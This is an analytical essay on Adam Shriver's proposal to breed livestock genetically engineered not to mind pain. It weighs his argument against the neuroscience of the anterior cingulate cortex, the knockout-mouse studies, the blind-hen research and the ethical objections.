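# Adam Shriver's proposal to engineer livestock that do not suffer from pain

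## What Shriver proposed and how his argument runs

Factory farms keep large numbers of pigs, cattle and chickens in close confinement to produce meat, milk and eggs cheaply. Philosophers who object to the suffering this causes have mostly asked people to stop eating the products, or asked farmers to treat the animals better. The philosopher Adam Shriver (2009) suggested changing the animals instead. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock: Can Technology Succeed Where Morality Has Stalled?*, published in the journal *Neuroethics*, he argued that if factory farming is going to continue, the animals now on those farms ought to be replaced with livestock genetically engineered to feel pain without suffering from it.

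Shriver was then a doctoral student at Washington University in St. Louis, in a program combining philosophy with neuroscience and psychology. In February 2010 he presented the idea to a general audience in the New York Times. "We are most likely stuck with factory farms," he wrote, in a passage that HuffPost reprinted. He later held research posts at the universities of Pennsylvania, British Columbia and Oxford, and in 2021 he joined a policy institute at Drake University in Iowa, according to the Harkin Institute's *Meet Dr. Adam Shriver*.

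### Pain and minding pain

Shriver's proposal rests on a distinction between the sensory and affective dimensions of pain. The sensory dimension is where the pain is, how intense it is and what it feels like (sharp, dull, burning). The affective dimension is how unpleasant it is, or how much the person minds it. Fuchs, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, trace the idea to Melzack and Casey, who proposed in 1968 that separate brain systems handle the two. The two dimensions are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because people who rate a pain as more intense usually rate it as more unpleasant too (*Pain and the emotional brain*, 2023).

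The evidence that the sensation of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness comes from patients. People on morphine often report that the pain is still there but bothers them less. Surgeons occasionally destroy part of the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the front of the brain, to treat pain that nothing else relieves. Afterwards patients can still locate the pain, but it troubles them less. Shriver also cites the reverse case, a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch and bodily sensation, who reported a vague unpleasantness but had no idea where it was or what it was like. Shriver says that the surgical patients still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, though the results are more mixed than that. In one series that Fuchs and colleagues describe, 22 of 35 patients with pain from terminal cancer got significant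 relief.

Shriver identifies suffering from pain with pain's affective dimension. He argues that doctors give morphine to prevent suffering and that it succeeds even though the sensory dimension remains, so anyone who insists that the remaining sensation is suffering has to contradict the patients.

The other half of the proposal is genetic. *Knockout*, from the US genome research institute NHGRI, defines a knockout as an organism in which scientists have inactivated or removed one or more chosen genes. Shriver drew on work by two laboratories whose knockout mice still reacted to heat or pressure but showed weaker signs of lasting or unpleasant pain. He reasoned that if the genes do the same job in pigs and cows, breeders could have affect-knockout livestock, his term for farm animals that lack the affective dimension of pain.

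### Why he thought morality had stalled

"Morality" in the subtitle refers to the vegetarian movement that grew up after Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), in which Singer argued that the suffering of animals on factory farms obliges people to stop eating meat produced there. Shriver grants that the movement has had some success, citing an estimate of more than 4.7 million vegetarians in the United States and new legal restrictions on how people may treat animals. But by his figures, Americans ate 222 pounds of meat each in 2007, up from 190 in 1975, and the population also grew. He concludes that factory farming caused more suffering in 2009 than when Singer wrote.

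Shriver's consumption figures are broadly correct. The National Chicken Council's long-run series of US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data gives 183.3 pounds for 1975 and 219.8 for 2007, a slightly steeper rise than his. Consumption was already falling when his paper came out, and it reached 200.0 pounds in 2014, so for some years a critic could have argued that he had given up too early on people eating less meat. That argument no longer works, because consumption was back up to 227.5 pounds in 2025, and USDA's *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* (2026) puts the supply for 2026 at 228.8.

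The same data, broken down by species, are more awkward for Shriver, because the increase he offers as proof of the stall came entirely from birds, which his remedy does not yet cover. Between 1975 and 2007, red meat consumption fell from 136.3 to 116.8 pounds a person, while poultry rose from 47.0 to 103.0. This helps him in one way, since he treats total meat consumption as the best available measure of total suffering, and pounds understate how many more animals were involved when it takes many chickens to yield as much meat as one steer. But the knockouts he describes are mice, he extends the results only to other mammals, and he names "cows and pigs for starters".

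The evidence on vegetarian numbers is thinner. The 4.7 million comes from Stahler (2006), *How Many Adults Are Vegetarian?*. In a telephone poll of 1,000 adults, 2.3 percent said they never ate meat, fish or fowl, and Stahler multiplied that share by the adult population in the 2000 census. A 2003 poll had found 2.8 percent. The sampling error was three points either way, so the two polls do not show a trend, and Stahler called the vegetarian share "relatively steady". Later polls do not settle whether it has changed. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman 2026) reports that the same organisation's January 2026 survey found 5 percent, or about 13 million adults, but that survey was online and worded the question differently. Gallup's *In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan* reports a fall from 6 percent in 1999 and 2001. If Shriver erred here, he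 gave the movement too much credit, and his claim that it has stalled is stronger.

### The seven premises

Shriver numbers his argument. Put in other words, it goes like this:

1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can.
2. Factory farming causes a great deal of unnecessary suffering.
3. If affect-knockout livestock replaced the present animals, factory farms would cause less suffering.
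4. Too few people will become vegetarian to end that suffering completely.
5. People would eat engineered food if it meant that they were no longer responsible for suffering, and if it did not burden their lives too much.
6. Producers can engineer such animals and use them for food without burdening people much.
7. So, from 2 to 6, replacing today's livestock with affect-knockout livestock would prevent unnecessary suffering.

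From 1 and 7 he concludes that we ought to make the replacement.

Premise 7 is an intermediate conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 establish that there is suffering to prevent and that engineering would prevent some of it. Premise 4 addresses the obvious reply that people could just stop eating meat. Premises 5 and 6 are needed because engineered animals won't spare other animals any suffering if nobody will buy them or they cost too much to raise. Together, these premises amount to a prediction about what would happen, and premise 1 turns it into an obligation.

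Shriver says that premises 3 to 6 are empirical and that any of them could turn out false. He therefore describes the argument as strong enough to justify investigating them, but not as conclusive. Premise 2, which he does not list, is also partly empirical, but the word "unnecessary" relies on Singer's moral judgment that an animal's interest in avoiding a life of suffering outweighs a diner's interest in a particular taste.

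As worded, premise 4 is hard to dispute, because hardly anyone expects vegetarianism to eliminate factory farming *completely*. The premise would stay true even if half the country gave up meat next year. The argument needs a comparison, which Shriver supplies a few pages later: people must be more willing to switch to engineered meat than to give up meat, and the suffering prevented must make up for the other drawbacks of switching. He says the strength of his case "crucially depends" on this claim, which is much easier to doubt than premise 4.

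Shriver's defense of premise 6 is the most practical part of his argument. He argues that the engineering would be a one-time cost, since the animals would pass the change on when they breed. He thinks the health risks are small because the knockouts remove a protein and add nothing new to the meat. He takes most seriously a complication raised by the work of Temple Grandin, who has long pointed out that well-treated animals arrive at slaughter with fewer bruises and give better meat. Animals that do not mind pain may fail to learn what to avoid and so bruise more, and farms might then have to pay for extra precautions. Shriver answers that stress also spoils meat and that affect-knockout animals might be less stressed, but he admits that no one could know before the animals existed.

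The argument's last step also has a gap. Even if a measure would prevent suffering, it does not follow that we ought to take it, because another measure might prevent more, or this one might do damage elsewhere. Shriver in effect concedes this when he writes that a full argument would have to cover the whole range of consequences and would not fit into one paper.

### From better consequences to no new wrong

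Shriver first argues in consequentialist terms, judging the proposal by its results. He relies on Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equal weight to the like interests of everyone affected, whatever their species. He compares existing farms with the same farms stocked with altered animals, and concludes that the latter are better because they contain less suffering. Herstein, in *Is Genetically Engineering Animals to Feel No Pain a Moral Solution?*, took the paper to be a utilitarian argument, which is accurate up to this point.

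Shriver also wants to persuade people who are not utilitarians. He quotes John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, who held that every ethical doctrine worth attention takes consequences into account and that one which did not "would simply be irrational, crazy". If unnecessary suffering is among the consequences that count, every serious ethical theory contains some reason to favour the engineered animals.

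The better outcome gives only some reason to make the change. A utilitarian must act on it, but someone who believes in rights or duties can accept that the outcome is better and still refuse. So Shriver also tries to show that the change would add no new wrong to the wrongs already done in factory farming. He replies to defenders of animal rights that farms will violate the animals' rights either way, and that it is better if the animals do not also suffer. He answers people who find engineered animals unnatural by pointing out, as Singer and Jim Mason do, that farmers already raise turkeys with breasts so large that the birds can reproduce only by artificial insemination.

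Shriver only has to show that farming affect-knockout livestock would be no worse than what happens now. He does not have to defend factory farming, or even claim that farming these animals would be right. But his argument depends entirely on the comparison. Readers who think factory farming can still be stopped will reject current practice as the baseline, and readers who think making such an animal is wrong in itself will say he has left that wrong out.

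### Three different promises

Shriver makes three different claims about what the engineering would achieve. In the abstract, he describes livestock with "a reduced or completely eliminated capacity to suffer". Completely eliminating that capacity would rule out fear and grief as well as pain. In his numbered argument, he claims only that the animals would lack the affective dimension of pain, so no pain would trouble them, though other things might. When he discusses mice engineered to lack two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, he says the change reduces the unpleasantness of chronic or persistent pain "rather than pain full stop". He thinks this would still leave farm animals better off than they are now.

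In Shriver's own examples, the benefit of a knockout depends on which kinds of suffering it reduces. Sows and veal calves that can barely move develop severe joint damage, and a knockout that dulled persistent pain might well help them. It would do little for an animal that the slaughterhouse fails to kill at once, whose pain is sudden and acute. Dairy cows show distress when farmers take their calves away, about once a year, but this is not bodily pain. Shriver connects it to the other cases through the ACC, which researchers have also implicated in social pain, anxiety and depression, and he mentions studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to their young after losing the ACC. He allows that a knockout that quieted the ACC might dampen all of these, or might affect only pain and leave fear, anxiety and depression fully present.

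Premise 3 requires a smaller reduction in suffering than premise 5 does. Premise 3 is true if suffering goes down at all, so relief from persistent pain could be enough. In premise 5, people accept the engineered food on condition that they are *no longer responsible for suffering*, and an animal that is still frightened, or still minds acute pain, does not meet that condition. The public acceptance Shriver hoped for therefore depends on eliminating suffering, but his evidence in 2009 was for smaller effects.

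### How much he claims

The strength of the conclusion also varies. According to the abstract, everyone concerned with animal welfare should agree that we ought to replace factory-farmed animals with ones less able to suffer, if we can. On the last page, Shriver concludes that people who want to eliminate unnecessary suffering ought to consider engineered livestock "a serious option", depending on how much suffering the change removes and on "a host of other complications". Someone could accept this weaker claim without accepting the first. The stronger claim got the attention. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anaesthe-steak™*, a blog post responding to the news coverage, presents Shriver as arguing that everyone who cares about animal welfare should support the replacement.

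The body of the paper is closer to the modest version. No genetically modified animal had yet been approved for commercial food production, and Shriver worries that approving affect-knockout animals would "open up the floodgates", with companies making further modifications that raised profits at the expense of human health, the environment or the animals. Workers might also handle animals more carelessly or cruelly if they believed that the animals could not suffer. As a safeguard, he adopts the philosopher Bernard Rollin's principle of conservation of welfare, under which engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would be without the engineering. He does not claim to know that the gains would outweigh these risks.

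Shriver would prefer that people gave up factory-farmed meat entirely, and he does not argue against vegetarianism. He argues that *if* we are going to eat such meat, the animals should have a reduced capacity to suffer. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, a later post on the Philosophy of Brains blog with replies to readers, he agreed that the solution "is not optimal" and that campaigners would still have good reasons to work for the end of factory farms. One reader had suggested that the animals' visible suffering might be the best means of ending factory farming. Shriver doubted this because meat consumption had grown despite years of campaigns highlighting that suffering, and he thought it unacceptable to let millions of animals suffer in the meantime.

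In a footnote, Shriver judges meat grown from cells in culture to be a better option than his own proposal, because it would remove any uncertainty about whether an animal was suffering. The campaign group PETA had offered a million-dollar prize for such meat, but in 2009 Shriver could not tell how close anyone was to producing it.

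## Whether disabling a gene can remove the unpleasantness of pain

Shriver claims in premise 3 that affect-knockout livestock would reduce suffering. This requires that the affective dimension of pain be separable from the sensory dimension in animals as well as in people, and that disabling a gene can separate them. Experiments on people and rats support the separation fairly well. The evidence that disabling a gene can achieve it comes from a few studies of mice, which have conflicting results about what the missing genes changed.

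### Evidence that the two dimensions come apart

Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997), in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a painful stimulus felt while its intensity stayed the same. Brain scans showed that activity also changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex. For the reverse case, unpleasantness without a location, Shriver cites a 57-year-old man who had had a stroke. Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999), in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*, tested him by stimulating his skin with a laser.

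Brain scans cannot show that the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) produces the unpleasantness of pain, because the region is also active when people shift their attention or notice a mistake. Some researchers have suggested that its activity during pain reflects only these processes. In response, Shriver cites experiments that interfere with the ACC directly. When Johansen and Fields injected an excitatory neurotransmitter into the ACC of rats, the animals learned to avoid a place where nothing had hurt them. Rats injected with an inhibitory neurotransmitter did not learn to avoid a place where they had been hurt.

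Fuchs and colleagues describe an experiment from their own laboratory in which they damaged a spinal nerve so that one of a rat's hind paws became hypersensitive. They then put the rat in a box with a dark half, which rats prefer, and a light half. They pressed on the sore paw when the rat was in the dark and on the healthy paw when it was in the light. Injured rats spent 60 to 65 percent of their time in the light. After the researchers destroyed the anterior cingulate cortex, that fell to about 30 percent, much the same as for uninjured rats, yet the sore paw was as sensitive to pressure as before. Damage to the part of the somatosensory cortex that serves the hind paws interfered with the paw's hypersensitivity, but the rats still avoided the dark.

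Losing the ACC does not remove all unpleasantness. In the surgical series that Fuchs and colleagues cite, 48 of 77 patients with non-cancer pain got significant relief, so more than a third did not. The ACC may also matter mainly for prolonged pain. Earlier studies had found that ACC lesions abolish avoidance learned from formalin, an irritant that hurts for an hour or more, but in *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*, such lesions did not abolish lasting avoidance learned from an electric shock to the foot.

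Newer research has tied the unpleasantness of pain to particular cells in the ACC. A 2026 review, *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, covers experiments in which injured animals learned to prefer a place where they had received pain relief. When researchers destroyed the ACC cells that carry a certain opioid receptor, the animals no longer formed that preference, although the pain treatment still made them less sensitive to touch and heat. They still learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they could still learn about rewards.

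Other results make the division between sensation and affect less clear. Ferreira, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *The anterior cingulate cortex mediates cisplatin-induced mechanical allodynia*, found that the ACC contributes to hypersensitivity to touch, which Fuchs and colleagues would count as sensory, in mice treated with a chemotherapy drug. *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* reports that silencing a group of cells in the prefrontal cortex, outside the ACC, made mice more sensitive to both pressure and heat. So a gene that acts in the ACC may also alter sensation, and some unpleasantness may arise outside the ACC.

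### Mice without AC1 and AC8

Shriver initially suggested disabling the genes for two enzymes, AC1 and AC8. When an active neuron takes in calcium, these enzymes make cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule that helps strengthen the neuron's connections. Injury strengthens connections in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), and the neuroscientist Min Zhuo and his colleagues think this helps pain persist.

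*Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Kim, Descalzi and Zhuo, 2010) describes the experiment Shriver relied on, which Feng Wei, Zhuo and others published in 2002. It used the formalin test, in which an experimenter injects formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, into a mouse's paw and times how long the mouse licks it. The mouse reacts immediately for about ten minutes, then has a longer reaction that can last two hours as the paw becomes inflamed. Mice lacking either enzyme reacted less than normal mice, and mice lacking both reacted less still. But the mice lacking these enzymes responded normally to brief heat and pressure.

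To find out whether the ACC was responsible, the researchers injected it with forskolin, a drug that makes related enzymes produce cyclic AMP. Shriver writes that this "completely restored persistent pain behaviors". Kim and colleagues report that the restored behaviour was a reaction to harmless touch, a day after a different injection that inflames the paw for several days. They do not report that forskolin restored the licking. This matters because Fuchs and colleagues' rats remained hypersensitive to touch after losing the ACC. The forskolin result does link the enzymes to the ACC, but through a measure that other researchers use for the sensory dimension of pain.

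The enzymes also matter outside the ACC. Vadakkan, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic reduction of chronic muscle pain in mice lacking calcium/calmodulin-stimulated adenylyl cyclases*, inflamed a leg muscle in mice lacking both enzymes. Injecting forskolin into the ACC brought back the hypersensitivity, and so did injecting it around the spinal cord, which carries pain signals to the brain. After formalin was injected into the muscle, the double knockouts reacted less than normal mice even in the first ten minutes, so the change did not always spare acute pain. The experiments were small, with eight double knockouts and four normal mice in the formalin test.

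These findings make it doubtful that the mice feel pain without minding it, but they do not refute premise 3, because a pig that simply felt less pain would still be better off. The relief may also come late. When Vadakkan and colleagues used an irritant that causes weeks of soreness, the double knockouts were as sensitive as normal mice up to the fifth day, and a clear difference appeared only on the ninth.

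### Mice without P311

Shriver's other candidate was the gene for P311, a small protein. In *Involvement of P311 in the affective, but not in the sensory component*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2008) found it by searching an atlas of where genes are active in the mouse brain. They ranked genes by their activity in the ACC minus their activity in the somatosensory cortex, and P311 came fourth.

The search compared the ACC with only one other brain area, though Shriver describes it as a search for genes highly active in the ACC "but not other areas of the brain". Sun and colleagues also found P311 in the amygdala and thalamus, both involved in pain affect, and in the hippocampus, the cerebellum and part of the brainstem. Their knockout mice lacked it everywhere. They say they cannot tell which region accounts for the effect, and that finding out would require deleting the gene in one region at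 a time.

The knockouts reacted normally to heat and pressure. Over an hour in the formalin test, 10 knockouts spent about as long licking and flinching as 9 normal mice did.

The difference appeared in conditioned place avoidance, which tests whether an animal learns to stay away from a place where it was hurt. Sun and colleagues used a box with two compartments that differed in colour, floor and smell, and first checked that no mouse strongly preferred either one. On each of the next three days, each mouse spent 35 minutes in one compartment in the morning, then got a formalin injection in the afternoon and spent 35 minutes in the other. On the fifth day, the mice could move freely between the compartments. The 16 normal mice avoided the compartment where they had been in pain, but the 16 knockouts did not.

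A mouse might fail this test because it did not mind the pain, or because it could not remember where the pain had happened. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues repeated the training with lithium chloride, which makes rodents feel ill without causing pain. The knockouts learned to avoid the compartment about as well as normal mice (10 animals per group). The researchers concluded that the knockouts could still learn from bad experiences and that their deficit was specific to pain.

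### Choosing a measure of unpleasantness

The two kinds of knockout gave opposite results on formalin licking. If licking shows how much a mouse minds pain, mice without AC1 and AC8 mind it less than normal, while mice without P311 mind it just as much as normal mice. If avoidance is the better measure, the P311 knockouts mind pain less, and we can't tell from the formalin test whether the AC1 and AC8 knockouts do too. Shriver presents both kinds as promising, but neither measure supports both.

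There is good reason to treat avoidance as better evidence of unpleasantness than other reactions to pain. Shriver notes that the spinal cord can produce many of those other reactions by itself, so they need not involve anything unpleasant. Reflexes cannot explain, however, why an animal changes where it goes because of an earlier pain.

It would be hard to settle the question by giving the avoidance test to mice without AC1 and AC8. *Study Links Chronic Pain to Signals in the Brain* (2003), a release from NINDS, the US neurological institute that part-funded the 2002 experiment, reports that these mice have several kinds of memory impairment, including one that affects learning to avoid situations associated with something unpleasant. If they kept returning to the place where they got formalin, nobody could tell whether the pain didn't bother them or they had forgotten it. Zhuo hoped to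 find "a magic protein that is only involved in pain", but said that researchers had been unable to find pain drugs without potentially serious side effects.

Sun and colleagues' lithium experiment makes P311 the better candidate, but this one control does not rule out every memory problem. If the illness caused by lithium was a stronger experience than the formalin, it could have hidden a mild weakness in learning. P311 is also present in the hippocampus, which is important for learning about places. The result comes from young male mice in one laboratory, with one kind of pain.

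In the lithium experiment, the knockout mice still found illness bad enough to avoid, so a pig with the same change would presumably still suffer from pneumonia or an infected gut, whether or not it minded the pain. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the mice still minded fear, hunger or separation. The P311 results therefore offer some support for premise 3, but much less for the idea of livestock that do not suffer.

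### Learning to avoid injury

The evidence that P311 knockouts do not mind pain is that they fail to learn where it happened. Livestock with the same deficit may keep going back to a sharp gate or a hot lamp. This difficulty underlies the bruising problem that Shriver took from Temple Grandin, and it is worse with disabling P311 than with giving a drug such as morphine, because the genetic change is permanent.

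Shriver replies that the knockout mice still react normally at the moment of injury, so they might protect themselves in many situations. He also reports that Zhou-Feng Chen, who led the P311 work, told him the mice survived in their cages without complications. He thinks the caged mice are a good model for sows and veal calves kept in pens too small for them to hurt themselves much. By the same reasoning, the change would be riskier for animals with room to move.

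Devolder and Eggel (2019), in *No Pain, No Gain?*, defend a similar proposal for laboratory animals and are more confident. They argue that animals with normal acute responses are unlikely to injure themselves more often, and that if an animal did bruise itself because it felt no pain, the bruise would not make it suffer. Sun and colleagues' mice are a problem for the first argument, because they pulled away from heat as fast as normal mice but did not learn to avoid the compartment. Devolder and Eggel are right that the bruise itself would not make the animal suffer, but wounds become infected, and a lame animal may not reach food or water. If illness, hunger and thirst still feel bad, an injury that does not hurt can cause suffering later.

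People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, recognise pain but seem indifferent to it. The philosophers Klein and Duval describe Nikola Grahek's argument that such patients feel pain but have no motivation to protect themselves. In *Asymbolia for pain*, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) studied six patients who seemed unable to learn how to escape or protect themselves. All six had damage to the insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain, so their cases are not direct evidence of what happens when the ACC changes. But they suggest that someone who stops minding pain entirely may also lose its protection, even if the sensation remains.

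### Other genetic routes

A more drastic approach also removes the sensation of pain. Some people are born unable to feel pain, sometimes because they lack a working form of Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to send signals. Shriver and McConnachie (2018) report in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare* that John Wood and colleagues reversed this kind of insensitivity in humans and mice with compounds that block the body's own opioids. In 2016, the biologist Kevin Esvelt used the finding to propose animals whose capacity for pain would normally be off but could be turned on when needed.

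Switching an animal's pain off and on would avoid the difficulty of distinguishing the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, and evidence from people supports the approach. A farmer could restore pain while young animals learned what to avoid, or before moving a herd, but could not predict when a cow would catch its leg in a fence. While the pain was off, the animal would lack even the acute responses that Shriver's knockouts keep.

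Devolder and Eggel also mention two genes, FAAH and FAAH-OUT. FAAH encodes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. They think findings about these genes suggest that it may be possible to target pain without damaging the capacity for good experiences. Shriver and McConnachie similarly note that people with congenital insensitivity to pain can still feel pleasure. Neither paper describes livestock with changes to FAAH or FAAH-OUT.

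Changing particular brain cells may be more promising than removing a gene from the whole body. Penn Medicine announced in January 2026 that researchers had developed a potential gene therapy that targets the brain circuits on which morphine acts, to reduce pain without the drug's dangerous side effects. A treatment given to individual patients would not suit livestock, because Shriver's costs stay low only if animals inherit the change. Kim and colleagues describe conditional knockouts, in which a gene is inactive only in chosen tissues, and animals with this change could in principle be bred. But the usual method adds an enzyme, Cre, to cut the gene out, so Shriver could no longer argue that the engineering adds nothing to the meat.

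### From mice to pigs, cattle and chickens

None of these knockout experiments used a farm animal. Chen told Shriver that P311 probably has a similar function in all mammals, and Sun and colleagues describe the protein as highly conserved, meaning it differs little between species. In a footnote, Shriver writes that it would be fairly easy to check whether a pig has P311 and to disable the gene, but he acknowledges that the effect might differ because knockouts do not always have the same results in more complex species. The longer gestation of farm mammals would also slow the work.

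Side effects are another reason to test the livestock themselves. P311 helps nerve fibres grow after injury, and earlier studies linked it to the development of smooth muscle. A sow might need the protein over several years of pregnancies and healing wounds, even if a caged mouse can do well without it. Sun and colleagues found normal movement and coordination in their mice, but they tested them at 8 to 12 weeks old, too early to show the effects of living longer without the protein.

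Since 2009, gene editing has made livestock much easier to engineer. In 2018, Shriver and McConnachie listed hornless cattle and livestock with greater resistance to several diseases as examples. But they still described proposals to eliminate the capacity for pain as "more speculative", and on the unpleasantness of pain they cited the same knockout research on mice that Shriver had used in 2009.

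Chickens are the hardest case, and the most important by number of animals. Birds lack the layered cortex that contains the ACC in mammals. Most neurons in the corresponding part of a bird's brain sit in clusters, and anatomists have not agreed that any one cluster is the equivalent of the ACC. Even if a chicken has the same gene as a mouse, the gene might do something else. Shriver and McConnachie assume, as most scientists who study the question do, that birds can suffer. But researchers cannot choose a gene to disable until they know what makes pain unpleasant for chickens.

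## Whether creating such animals would wrong them

Philosophers were already arguing about engineered chickens when Shriver wrote. Thompson (2008) described the "blind chicken problem" in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*. Hens in large flocks peck out one another's feathers and sometimes kill each other, but hens blinded by a natural mutation seem to do so less. If blind hens have better lives in crowded sheds, farmers apparently ought to switch to them. Yet most people think it would be wrong to breed hens to be blind. Thompson looked for a good argument for that judgment and found mostly fallacies and question-begging.

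His paper came out about five months before Shriver submitted his own, and Shriver does not cite it. Shriver wanted to show that engineered livestock would add no new wrong to factory farming, but in 2009 he answered only the objections that the animals have rights and that they are unnatural. He and McConnachie took up most of the other objections in 2018.

Thompson discusses disenhancement, or producing animals that lack a capacity normal for their species so that they fare better in the conditions farmers keep them in. He distinguishes two routes. In "dumb down", researchers find the genetic or neurological basis of a capacity such as sight and produce animals without that capacity. In "build up", they start from cells in a dish and grow something that yields meat or eggs but has no brain or nervous system. Affect-knockout livestock would come from dumbing down. Building up raises fewer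 moral problems, because something without a mind cannot suffer and, on most theories, has no rights.

Thompson tentatively suggested that making such animals might be wrong because it would show arrogance, coldness and greed in the people who do it. The philosopher Clare Palmer replied that someone could do the same work with humility and compassion, and that ordinary selective breeding would be just as vicious. Thompson's suggestion applies better to a company that wants to pack more pigs into a shed than to Shriver, who wants the pigs to suffer less. It also concerns the makers' character, so it would not show that anyone had wronged the animals.

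### How blind hens actually fare

The first evidence in favour of blind hens came from Ali's 1983 thesis, *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens*, which compared blind and sighted hens for two months, at two densities and in two flock sizes. The blind hens laid 12.7 percent more eggs, ate 44.1 grams less feed each per day and had better feather cover. Crowding also affected their performance less. Ali and K. M. Cheng published the work in 1985, and philosophers debating the issue relied on it for years. Hens of another blind strain, the Smokey Joe, start laying earlier and lay more eggs than sighted hens, according to The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007). But a hen that lays more eggs does not necessarily have a better life. Ali concluded that the blind birds simply needed less energy for other activities.

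Later studies were less encouraging. In *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (2011), Collins, Forkman and colleagues compared 20 chicks from a different blind line with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks weighed less from two weeks of age, pecked less at their surroundings and were less likely to gather or do the same thing at the same time. They also walked in circles, pecked at the air and stared upwards. They seemed less stressed than sighted chicks when alone, but the researchers concluded that blindness probably harmed their welfare.

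A follow-up experiment added a line that hatches sighted and then goes blind. Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, found that chicks of both lines had trouble finding or eating food in their first week. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge*, had already reported some of the results. Nearly 30 percent of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4 percent of the sighted ones. As adults, sighted hens spent 21.2 percent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6 percent for hens that had gone blind later and 8.2 percent for hens blind from hatching.

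Sandøe and colleagues suggest that blind hens looked good in the 1985 study because the sighted hens were doing so badly, with a lot of feather-pecking and cannibalism. The birds' ages may also matter, since Ali and Cheng studied hens from 20 to 28 weeks old and would have missed any chicks that starved soon after hatching. The studies also involved different mutations. In *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear*, Cheng (2026) returned to the original blind line, compared the blind birds with sighted birds from the same matings, and found no difference in weight. Cheng reports that the blind chicks quickly found food and water by walking in circles, a behaviour that Collins and colleagues count as abnormal.

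Cheng also tested fear by turning birds on their backs and timing how long they lay still. Frightened chickens stay down longer, and the blind birds generally got up sooner than sighted ones. By day 70, only the males still showed this difference, but egg farmers keep hens. The mutation also disrupts a signalling molecule used in both the eye and the brain, so the blind birds may have got up sooner without being less afraid.

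These results are a reason not to predict an animal's welfare from the loss of one capacity. Chickens use their sight to find food, stay with the flock and explore, so blindness can stop them pecking each other but leave them hungry and isolated. The P311 and AC1/AC8 genes also have more than one function. Still, Shriver's proposal is more direct than blinding hens, because blindness helps a hen only if it reduces pecking, whereas the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself.

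Shriver and McConnachie warn against assuming that an animal without a normal capacity must be worse off. They cite research in which blind people and people with spinal injuries report being much happier than others expect. They are right that the question needs evidence. Some now exists for blind chickens, and most of it points to worse welfare, at least in two of the lines.

### Webster's argument against welfare-only views

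Even if blind hens fare badly, some other disenhanced animal might fare well. On a welfare-only view, nothing matters in our dealings with animals except how well their lives feel to them and to others affected. Someone who holds such a view seems bound to welcome that animal. The animal welfare scientist John Webster thinks this discredits the view. His examples are blind hens in battery cages and pigs engineered to lack awareness, and Sandøe and colleagues set out his argument in four steps:

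1. If a welfare-only view is right, any manipulation that gives farm animals better welfare is superior to the way farms treat them now.
2. Breeding blind hens would give laying hens better welfare.
3. Breeding blind hens is not superior to the way farms treat hens now.
4. So no welfare-only view is right.

If affect-knockout pigs take the place of blind hens, step 2 becomes much the same claim as Shriver's premise 3.

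Sandøe and colleagues think the newer studies refute step 2 for hens, but they admit that this is lucky, because a different case could turn out the other way. Their main reply is to step 3. They argue that breeding blind hens is not wrong just because most people think it is, as Thompson observes. People may also be confusing the judgment that blind hens are the wrong solution with the judgment that they are no improvement. Sandøe and colleagues compare enriched cages, which give hens a perch, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe. Someone could think these cages are better than anything else now available and still oppose them because they hold back the development of a safe free-range system. A person who cares only about welfare can oppose blind hens for the same reason, if a better system is likely and blind hens would delay it.

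This reply saves welfare-only views, but it relies on the same gap that weakens the last step of Shriver's argument. It does shift the burden of proof to Shriver's opponents. If farms will keep producing animals anyway, and a change would improve the animals' lives without blocking anything better, opponents have to say what matters more than the animals' welfare.

### Disgust and unnaturalness

Many people are repelled by the idea. Shriver and McConnachie describe an experiment in which people hypnotised to feel disgust at certain words judged actions more harshly when the descriptions contained those words. In another experiment, people judged an action more harshly after watching a film scene with faeces and vomit in it. So disgust can make an act seem worse than it is. But some disgusting acts really are wrong, and the experiments do not show whether creating such animals is one of them.

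Disgust is unlikely to explain all the opposition. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post mentions a survey in which vegetarians and people in animal protection strongly opposed creating pain-free laboratory animals. The post suggests that such people see the proposal as the wrong answer because the obvious response to hurting animals is to stop hurting them. Its author replies that if an animal does not mind a procedure, the procedure does not wrong it. A reader asked whether it would be acceptable to make slaves who enjoyed slavery. The author answered that contented slaves would still have frustrated interests, unless they lacked the capacity for self-determination.

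That exception is a problem, because most people would think it even worse to create slaves with no capacity to want freedom. The reply works only if something about human autonomy makes it wrong to engineer away and pigs have nothing comparable. Bernard Rollin took roughly this position. He thought we value reason and freedom in people whether or not they make people happier, but that no such values count against changing a farm animal.

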